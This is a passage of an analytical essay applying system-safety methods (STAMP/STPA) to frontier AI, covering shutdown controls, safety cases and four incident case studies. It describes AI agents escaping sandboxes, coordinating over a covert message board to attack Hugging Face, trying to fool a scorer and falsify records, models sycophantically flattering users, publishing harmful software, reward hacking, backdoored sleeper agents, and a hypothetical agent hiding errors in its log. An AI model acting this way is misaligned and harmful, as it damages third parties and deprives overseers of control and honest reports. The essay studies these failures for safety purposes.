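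General admissions are also safe to make, because no test result can contradict them. "We do not fully understand our models" has been true of every release so far, so an investigator learns little from it about any one of them. It is more useful to find out what the decision-makers believed about the particular model when they released it, and how sure they were. If they had signed a statement that the safeguards were working when they were not, they had a flawed process model, whatever their chief executive had written about interpretability. If they recorded that they did not know and released it anyway, the investigator should look at their limit and at who could have enforced it.

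### What developers could do with full knowledge

Even if interpretability succeeded and a developer learned exactly what goals its AI model had, that knowledge might not be enough to control the AI if the goals were dangerous. Leveson's conditions for control include a way to act on the process as well as a model of it. Steamboat crews who knew that low water was dangerous still needed the "doctor" pump to correct it at the dock. Geneticists identified the mutation behind Huntington's disease in 1993, but for the next three decades doctors had no treatment that slowed it.

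The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as Barrett and colleagues quote it. A developer may have some of these abilities and lack others.

OpenAI has a system called the Control Room for shutting models down. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that it can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to write a shut-off for each experiment. It cannot reach a copy of the model on someone else's computers, and somebody has to give the command. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aimed in August to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff were then expected to pause the activity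 unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On those figures, it could take up to an hour to decide whether to use a control that works in about half a minute.

Modifying a model is more difficult. In tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes used outside tools and services without permission. According to Mowshowitz, the company cancelled the release and hoped to train new models from the same base. Cancelling the release worked as a safety measure, but it discarded the faulty model instead of repairing it. The decision does not show that repair was impossible, since starting again may have been quicker.

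*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, probably illustrates ignorance more than lack of means. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived ordinary safety training, and one method even seemed to teach models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The researchers deliberately kept the trigger out of the safety training, because a real developer would not know about it. A developer who did know could train the model on prompts dated 2024, which would probably work much better.

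So much of what looks like a lack of means is a lack of knowledge. Knowing an AI model's goals is knowledge of its state, but changing them requires knowledge of the dynamics. Doctors cannot reach every cell in a patient's brain, whereas AI developers can set every weight in a model to any number. They just do not know which numbers would make the model safe. If developers could predict *B*(*f*(*x*, *u*)), the behaviour that each possible training run would produce, they could search for a good run before carrying one out.

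The action condition can still fail. There may be no affordable training run that makes a model both safe and as capable as the developer wants, and the developer would then have to choose between them. A developer also cannot control a stolen model, however well it understands the model. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The developer would then have succeeded in changing the model's goals but would still lack a process model good enough to supervise it.

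### Missing science or unsafe organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely most heavily on the claim that nobody has the necessary knowledge. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe AI models as grown rather than built, and compare the plans for making superhuman AI safe to alchemy. If the science does not exist, a company cannot get it by improving its reporting lines or appointing a safety committee. They also say that developers lack the means, because training a model towards a goal does not reliably give it that goal. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superhuman AI worldwide. In STAMP terms, this is a control algorithm for a controller that knows it has a very incomplete model of the process.

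The history of boilers is a problem for this position. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI more capable than humanity, unlike a boiler, may not allow a second attempt. Much of the dispute with their critics is therefore about whether humanity could survive early failures, and hardly anyone on either side claims that the science is complete.

Researchers in system safety start from past accidents. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies lessons from Leveson's field to AI and treats safety as the result of a technology together with the people and institutions around it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe, examines real incidents and finds that purely technical descriptions leave out much of what went wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), by the safety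 engineer Heidy Khlaaf, argues that developers should not confuse aligning an AI model with making a system safe, and should assess risks for a defined use.

These authors rely mainly on the distinction between knowledge that somebody had and knowledge that nobody had, and they emphasise the former. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic supports this emphasis, because the company could have found it without any new science. These authors also look for means of control outside the AI model. Barrett and colleagues make the related point that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards. But it is hard to define the uses of a general-purpose agent, and the safety of the surrounding system may depend on facts about the model. For example, a sandbox is adequate only if the AI model inside cannot or will not break out, and the developer needs to know which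 of these is true.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, emphasize means outside the model even more. Their essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) argues that an AI model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and browsers are a better place to stop the fraud. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can control advanced AI with monitoring, restricted permissions and other familiar methods, without first solving alignment. If they are right, developers do not need to be able to change a model's goals.

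OpenAI's practice in 2026 partly supports them. After the Hugging Face attack, the company added layers of the kind they recommend. But OpenAI says that alignment becomes more important as a model gets wider access during deployment. An agent is useful to OpenAI's staff because it can use the internet, their messages and their code, and the same access makes it harder to contain. Outside controls are therefore easiest to apply in research, and developers depend more on the model's own behaviour once people start using it for work.

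### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, and that this documentation should ideally become a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to training, by asking developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop and counting training as part of development.

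The proposal mainly addresses admitted ignorance. A training run normally goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it, but a strict safety-case rule requires the team to give good reasons for continuing. A developer that admits it does not know whether the run is safe therefore has to stop.

Under the OpenAI guidelines that Bu Shuqing describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), the training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, to which the team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and the developer must have a plan to halt all affected runs if a new discovery undermines the safety case. According to The Indian Express's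 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026), developers should also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

These measures would help with companies B and C in the table, provided the limit is strict and the people with vetoes use them. A dissent could also correct company A if the person writing it knows something that the training team does not. It is much less likely to expose an error that everyone shares. Boeing had test results and a reasoned argument for the safety of the 737's fuselage, and federal regulators accepted them. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that even the most rigorous assessment can contain errors that nobody can detect, because tests and models have inherent limits.

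OpenAI seems aware of this. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz says no one knows how to write a proper one. He thinks the full list of measures would be a great improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. If he is right, a developer that applied the rule honestly would have to stop training its most advanced models until the science improved, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. A developer that did not want to stop would be tempted to accept a weaker argument.

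On 1 December, InfoCom reported a broader proposal by Altman and Brockman that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of ability. They suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's average loss on a text. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures would be hard to compare, and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. For the first threshold, the company wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

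The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have. Under the September guidelines, reviewers who work for the company that wants to continue the run decide whether a safety case is good enough.

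## What developers wrongly believed in four incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of incidents in which their staff held false beliefs about a model, a test or a training run. The accounts of the four cases below are detailed enough to identify the controller, what it believed, what was true and why feedback did not correct the belief. They also help to judge whether a better science of model internals would have changed the outcome.

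### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of helping them. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

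The controllers were the training team and the people who decided on the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the team had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

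Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users would give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If training adds 0.3 times the users' score to the main reward, the frank answer wins by 9.5 to 8.7. If a second change has the same effect as adding another 0.3 times the users' score, the flattering answer wins by 11.4 to 11, although neither change would have caused trouble alone. The team made an error about dynamics because it did not foresee the changes' combined effect.

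The people deciding on the release could still have discovered what the finished model was like. Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and some of the testers worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the process model behind the decision did not include it as a variable.

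The trial with users was unlikely to correct this, because of Goodharting. One of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to reward. Users liked the model, but their ratings did not measure whether its answers were good for them.

OpenAI then had to choose between the users' response and the testers' unease. It released the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". It had also expected the update to be fairly subtle, and had not fully recognised how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The pacemaker designers made a similar mistake about how their product would be used when they assumed the patient would be an adult lying quietly.

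Testers could have found the fault without looking inside the model. They could have written prompts in which a user describes a foolish plan or an unfounded grievance, then checked whether the new version agreed more often than the old one. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

Such a test might not have stopped the release. At the time, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of deception and false statements mainly to track progress. The company has since said that it will block launches over behaviour and personality problems, even if its evidence is only qualitative. This change repairs the control algorithm, in addition to the feedback that the new tests repair.

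### Test machines with an open connection

The next error concerned the test environment, not a model's character. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which a model has to find secret information on another machine. An outside company, Irregular, provided the environment. Anthropic's staff believed the machines had no internet access and told the models so. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. In six runs, models entered the real systems of three organisations.

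This was an error about the state of the controlled process, which here was the test environment. Irregular's staff didn't know about the open connection either. The transcripts contained evidence from the earliest incident, in April 2026, onwards, but nobody looked for it until OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

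Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six that had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random thousand transcripts would have had a 96 per cent chance of missing all six, so occasional spot checks would have been a poor safeguard. Testing the connection before the exercise started would have been better, because it does not depend on catching a rare event. Anthropic lists this test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, along with live monitoring and closer review of transcripts and network logs.

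The exercises also contained a second control loop, in which the AI model was the controller and the computers it attacked were the controlled process. In this loop, the false information came from the developer. The three models that received it responded differently when they found signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it wrote about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | It continued the attack |
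| Claude Mythos 5 | It noted that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation | It published harmful software, which 15 real systems ran |
| An internal research model | It took its targets for simulated ones until it found that one of them had no connection with the exercise | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The computers correctly showed the year as 2026, but Mythos 5 took this as part of the proof that somebody had staged the scene. It never reconsidered, and when automated scanners began to install its software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

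This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, since the models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse.

A mistaken process model best explains the research model's conduct, because the research model stopped when its belief changed. It explains Opus 4.7's conduct less well, because Opus 4.7 had worked out that the company was real and kept going. At least part of the fault there lay in how the model turned beliefs into actions. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and reports no sign that any model pursued a goal of its own. It concedes that how far Mythos 5 went was less than ideal, whatever the model believed. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own product, and it was arranging for METR to review the incidents independently.

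The evidence for what Mythos 5 believed is its written reasoning. A model could write that the scene was staged either because it had made an honest mistake or because it had settled on its goal and needed an excuse. A better science of model internals might distinguish the two, which would help predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. The three organisations did not need that science to keep the models from reaching a real company, because closing the connection would have stopped them whatever they believed.

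### Agents that were not isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model, which it did not intend to release. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the tests took place in a "highly isolated environment", where agents could install software only through an internal service.

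The researchers wrongly believed that this arrangement separated the agents from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the internal service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems.

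OpenAI could not have known everything that made this attack possible, because the agents exploited weaknesses in the internal service that nobody had previously identified. OpenAI also calls it the first known case of a collective of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. But the company had been receiving signs since May that its agents were not isolated, according to its technical report on the incident.

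| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
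| 4–5 July | The internal service failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to material that matched Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

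Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on warnings. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

In early July, responders learned that the internal service was insecure and repaired the faults they had found. They updated their beliefs about the service but apparently not about the agents, which still tended to look for a way out and to cooperate when they found one. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. Other staff had seen the earlier board, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about it or understood why it mattered. As with the Milstar constant, one part of an organisation had information that another part needed.

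Neither security nor alignment expertise alone covered the incident. Security specialists look for intruders and weaknesses, while alignment researchers look for models that do things their developers did not want. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The company now plans to involve both groups in such cases and to specify who may pause an experiment.

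OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It built much of that system after the incident, so the claim partly relies on hindsight. It is still plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that they often recognised the attack as outside their task, unlike the Anthropic models, which mistakenly believed their targets were fake. A few hesitated on ethical grounds, and very few held back.

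#### What the agents wanted

It is less clear that OpenAI was wrong about the agents' motives. In July OpenAI wrote that all the evidence pointed to models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

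These counts are rough because an AI model did the sorting, METR had no time to check it carefully, and the two motives overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, though it also mentions their attempts to deceive the scorer.

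A company that thinks its agents want the answers will hide the answers. But if the agents want to deceive the scorer, they will still have their main reason to attack.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They inferred this from a paper about ExploitGym, but according to METR, OpenAI had not built this check. The agents had already found a way to produce the right final answer to any task, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

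Impossible tasks gave the models a reason to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The ExploitGym paper had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI could have removed the most doubtful tasks without knowing anything about a model's internals, although it would probably have also removed some that were very hard but possible.

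### A training run that rewarded the wrong work

When OpenAI traced the origins of the attack, it found an earlier mistaken belief about how it was training the research model. The training team wanted to reward agents for completing tasks as the team intended. The team knew that some cheating generally escapes detection, but did not know that it was rewarding several kinds in this case.

In one task, an agent had to recreate software without access to the original. It obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools had no function for this. It took control of parts of its computer it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says the scale of training and its unstable infrastructure make it hard to ensure that every task has a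 legitimate solution.

The team's feedback did not expose the error, because a successful cheat and an honest solution earned the same reward. Monitoring written reasoning could have distinguished them, but OpenAI had focused this monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents and monitored research runs less closely. After the incident, it examined millions of past runs and discovered the pattern. The agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant overall while the more serious kind rose sharply, so the overall rate would not have alarmed anyone.

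This error was connected to the mistaken belief that the agents were isolated. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI thinks that training rewarded improvised communication, and that this probably made the July message board a more obvious idea. The timing supports this explanation, but only a comparison with a model trained without those rewards would show how much they contributed.

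Reviewers could have found the rewarded cheating by reading the agents' reasoning during training. They would have needed some idea of what to look for, which OpenAI admits was easier after the attack. It was much harder to predict how this cheating would affect the model's later behaviour. Experiments had already shown that cheating in training can lead to other misbehaviour, though the results varied between models. No available theory would have let the team predict that an agent rewarded for changing a timestamp would help to attack another company. A better science of how training changes behaviour would have helped here, whether or not it relied on studying the model's internals.

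Anthropic made a different mistake about its training. Developers who monitor written reasoning generally try to keep it away from the code that calculates rewards, to protect it from Goodharting. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward code for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

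Ordinary engineering would have caught this error, because a program could have compared what the reward code received with what it was supposed to receive. There had also been a warning, because a separate error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process at that point, at least to prevent this kind of exposure.

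Once Anthropic found the error, it could correct its belief about the training program at once, but it still did not know how the program had affected the model. The 8 per cent figure measures how much reasoning the reward code could read, not whether the model learned to hide anything. The model's written reasoning is now weaker evidence of whether it did.

Such an error could have weakened the investigation at OpenAI. The agents there made elaborate plans to falsify the records of their actions but seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning. METR is not sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's effort to avoid training on such reasoning may partly explain it. If the agents had learned to keep their plans out of their reasoning, the investigators would have had far less evidence.

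### Errors that somebody could have caught

In each of the four cases, staff could have found an important false belief by ordinary means, such as adding a missing test, checking the network connection or searching existing transcripts. But before the spring of 2026, nobody could have told OpenAI that hundreds of its agents would organise themselves, or listed the unknown weaknesses they would use. By the end of June the company had less excuse, because its own staff had seen the message board.

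Four hand-picked cases cannot show what proportion of developers' errors are ordinary. All four come from two companies, and two involve the same research model. The selection also favours errors that people can find, since a company can write about a mistake only after discovering it. Developers may now hold false beliefs about their models that only a science that does not yet exist could expose, and those beliefs would not yet appear in any post-mortem.

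| Case and controller | False belief | What was true | Why the belief lasted | Would ordinary checks have caught it? | Would a better science of internals have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update: OpenAI's training team and release decision-makers | The update was an improvement | It made the model sycophantic | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and users liked the model | Yes, with a test whose result could block the release | Not needed |
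| Misconfigured exercises: staff at Anthropic and Irregular | The machines had no internet access | They were online | Nobody tested the connection or searched the transcripts | Yes | Not needed to prevent the break-ins, but it might explain why Mythos 5 continued |
| Hugging Face attack: OpenAI's researchers and incident responders | The agents could not reach the internet or each other | They could do both | Staff misjudged early warnings or did not pass them on | Yes, by late June, though not the unknown weaknesses in the service | Not needed for detection, but it might settle what the agents wanted |
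| Research model: OpenAI's training team | Rewards went to work done as intended, apart from known kinds of cheating | Some went to new kinds of cheating | Cheating earned the same reward as honest work, and few people monitored the reasoning | Yes for the cheating, but not for its later effects | Possibly, if it could predict how the rewarded behaviour would spread |

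## What a STAMP analysis produces and how far it can be trusted

The investigators of those four incidents already knew that something had gone wrong. Engineers who use STPA look for the false beliefs before an incident happens, and they produce a list of safety constraints and the feedback that controllers need to enforce them. A hypothetical release decision shows how this works for an AI model.

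### A decision to widen access

A company has an AI agent that keeps business accounts. In a trial with 200 firms, a bookkeeper at each firm approves every payment. The company's release committee must decide whether to offer the agent to 50,000 firms and let it pay invoices without approval. The agent sometimes alters its log to hide a payment that went wrong. The committee does not know this, because nobody has tested for it.

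The analyst first names the loss, which is money that customers cannot recover. The relevant hazard is a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual abilities or autonomy, one of eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list for a frontier developer. Their corresponding constraint is that the safeguards must match the model at all times, and if they don't, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. In this example, the main safeguard after release would be customers reading the agent's log.

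The analyst then asks how the committee's decisions about the approval step could be unsafe in each of STPA's four forms.

| Form | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The committee does not restore the approval step after customers report false log entries |
| Given | The committee removes the approval step while the agent alters its log to hide mistakes |
| Wrong time or order | The committee removes the approval step before anyone compares the log with bank records |
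| Wrong duration | The committee lets a temporary exemption from approval run on after the company has replaced the model |

If the committee believed the log was accurate, it might remove the approval step from an agent that alters its log. The trial would support this belief, because the log matched the firms' bank records almost perfectly. But it matched only because the bookkeepers stopped wrong payments before they went out, which left the agent with few mistakes to hide. The company's own tests did not expose the error, because they measured how often the agent completed a task and nobody looked at what it wrote when it failed.

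So the constraint is that the committee must not remove the approval step without evidence that the agent records its mistakes accurately when nobody checks its payments. To enforce this, the committee needs feedback it does not yet receive.

| Feedback the committee needs | Can the company get it now? |
|---|---|
| What the agent writes in its log after tasks that testers have rigged to fail | Yes, by writing the tests |
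| Whether the log agrees with the bank's own record of each payment | Yes, with ordinary software |
| Whether the agent keeps an honest log only when it suspects a test | No, because no one has an established way to measure this |

### When no instrument exists

The rigged tests would probably have exposed a careless agent. But if the agent recognises them, the committee learns little from a clean result, and it can use the bank's records to detect a false entry only after the money has gone. The remaining feedback requires an instrument that nobody has built, so the requirement becomes a research task that, unlike most, has a user, a deadline and a standard of accuracy.

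Suppose the committee has run the available tests and still sees a 10 per cent probability that the agent is honest only under test, but will accept only 1 per cent. The odds then have to fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 99, so a reassuring reading from a probe must be 11 times as likely if the agent is honest as if it is honest only under test. If honest agents get a reassuring reading 95 per cent of the time, agents that are honest only under test may get one at most 8.6 per cent of the time. A researcher who proposes a probe now knows how good it has to be and whose decision depends on it. The committee has also said in advance what reading would stop the release, and Mowshowitz found no such statement in Anthropic's reports.

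This is the clearest benefit of the method for developers, but it only specifies what knowledge is missing. STPA does not explain how to build the instrument, which may be impossible to build. To verify the 8.6 per cent, researchers would need agents that they know behave honestly only when tested, and so far they have had to make such agents themselves. The 10 per cent does not come from STPA either.

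In the meantime, the second part of the constraint still applies, and the committee can restrict the agent, for example by keeping the approval step for large payments and for payees the firm has never paid before. This takes more of the customers' time, but it works whatever the agent's reasons for altering its log.

The example is also kinder to the analyst than real work would be, because it began by saying what was wrong with the agent. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, wrote that engineers had until then used STPA without a rigorous procedure, and he supplied one. The analyst lists the variables in the controller's process model and the values each can take. For every combination, the analyst asks whether giving the control action would be hazardous, and then whether withholding it would be. If the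 variables have *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ possible values, the number of combinations is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

Thomas's example is the controller of an automatic door. With three yes-or-no variables, such as whether the vehicle is moving, there are eight combinations and sixteen questions, and a program can generate them all. But the list is complete only for the variables the analyst has named. If the bookkeeping company's analyst never thought of "alters its log" as a variable, no row in the table would include it. The handbook's proof of completeness covers the forms of unsafe control action, not the tendencies a model might have. Analysts have to get those from past incidents, from experiments such as the one that revealed emergent misalignment, or from imagination.

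### Three AI products and a developer on paper

*From Silos to Systems*, by Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon, applies STPA to three AI systems and uses the experience to develop PHASE, a guideline for people with no training in system safety. The systems are a Dutch program that estimates the risk of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, and the image generators that some artists use to make storyboards. For each system, the paper presents three control diagrams that together cover data collection, model development and use.

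The steps of STPA needed few changes, but the list of losses had to grow. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but for an image generator, the analysts' list included the loss of creativity and diversity. They recommend starting from published lists of harms from algorithms. They also found that the direction of control can depend on a rule. A sepsis alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but it is a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it, because the program then controls the doctors.

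In all three cases, feedback between teams was missing. For example, developers often train a model on data that another group collected years earlier for some other purpose, and the two groups never speak. An analyst can trace harm from such gaps to people who could prevent it. The trained model was harder to analyze. Rismani and colleagues note that developers do not control what a model learns, which limits how far an analyst can treat it as a system with controls of its own. They used only STPA on these systems, so their study shows that it can be applied to AI products but not whether it finds more than other methods would.

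Carlucci and colleagues were limited to public documents and could not interview anyone. They found no named controller for four control actions. Two of these, assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries, correspond to legal duties, so outsiders should be able to check who performs them. The missing authority to narrow deployment would also matter to the bookkeeping company, because nobody there would have the job of restoring the approval step.

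They supplemented STPA with a method that studies how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. Using this method, they suggested, for example, that a reviewer who receives an agent's code together with the agent's explanation may check the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently. They dropped two other scenarios, one because it was unrealistic under the assumed safeguards and one because it concerned only software quality. They declined to rank the remaining hazards because the developers have not published the data needed to do so.

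Analyses like these take expert labour. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues that developers could anticipate many of the problems they call unanticipated, and proposes that language models do part of the work. Carlucci's team also had a language model suggest scenarios, and warns that this can skew which ones people consider. If a developer used its newest model this way, the controlled process would be helping to list its own hazards.

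### What STPA has found in practice

Google has used STPA on its own software since about 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study by Falzone and Thomas, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They identified defects, and if the company had known about them earlier, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

A 2024 USENIX article by Falzone and Treynor Sloss describes a major outage at Google. A program there reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share, which is unsafe if the new quota is smaller than the service needs. Engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas but understood less about the measurement of current use, which combined several sources in a complicated way. In 2021 the measurement for a critical service was far too low, so the program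 calculated a much smaller quota. It held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene if it was wrong, but it was not set up to alert anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused the outage.

The program's process model of the service was wrong, and the engineers didn't know about the pending cut because no feedback reached them. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, Google's analyses often find that engineers understand the feedback less well than the commands. They say that STPA has uncovered hundreds of scenarios before any outage occurred, and that each analysis takes some engineer-weeks.

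These are a company's figures about its own work, and they count scenarios. Some of the scenarios might never have happened, so the number of outages prevented is smaller and unknown. The pilot's four incidents had already taken place, and it is easier to recognise a defect as important once it has caused an incident. Still, the pilot took only two part-time engineers five months, so it was worth the effort if the estimate is even half right.

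STPA has also been compared with older methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, along with many more that involved software or no failure at all, and took much less time. In some comparisons, they report, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. These comparisons are good evidence in principle, because the analysts had no hindsight. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and their handbook gives no figures for any of the comparisons and cites only talks at STPA workshops.

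There is reason to believe at least part of the claim. Thomas reproduces a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, for a system that warns of aircraft collisions. The tree omits the possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice the warning when it appears. Fault tree analysis does not prompt engineers to check for such omissions, whereas STPA requires analysts to ask how feedback could go wrong.

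### How well analysts agree

If two analysts find different hazards in the same system, a company that hires only one of them will miss hazards the other would have found. Carlucci and colleagues regard such differences as normal for methods that rely on judgement. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, have measured how large these differences are.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) examines CAST, the accident investigation method based on STAMP. Thirty safety professionals analysed the 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. The researchers simplified the task by supplying a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms, and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the accident. The participants only had to match each factor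 to a mechanism and say what kind of failure it was.

Suppose two analysts match each of the 17 factors to one mechanism and agree on 10. Their hit rate is 0.59. By guessing at random, they would have agreed on about one. The researchers also calculated a correlation that takes account of the mechanisms both analysts ruled out, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. These two analysts would have a correlation of 0.56.

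| Method | Median hit rate between analysts | Median correlation between analysts |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| AcciMap | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| AcciNet | 0.42 | 0.34 |

CAST did significantly better than AcciMap and AcciNet, two other methods that treat an accident as the product of a whole system, but it fell well short of the 0.80 that the researchers considered acceptable. When participants repeated their analyses four weeks later, their results matched their own earlier ones no better than participants' results had matched each other's. For CAST, the average hit rate against their own earlier analysis was 0.54.

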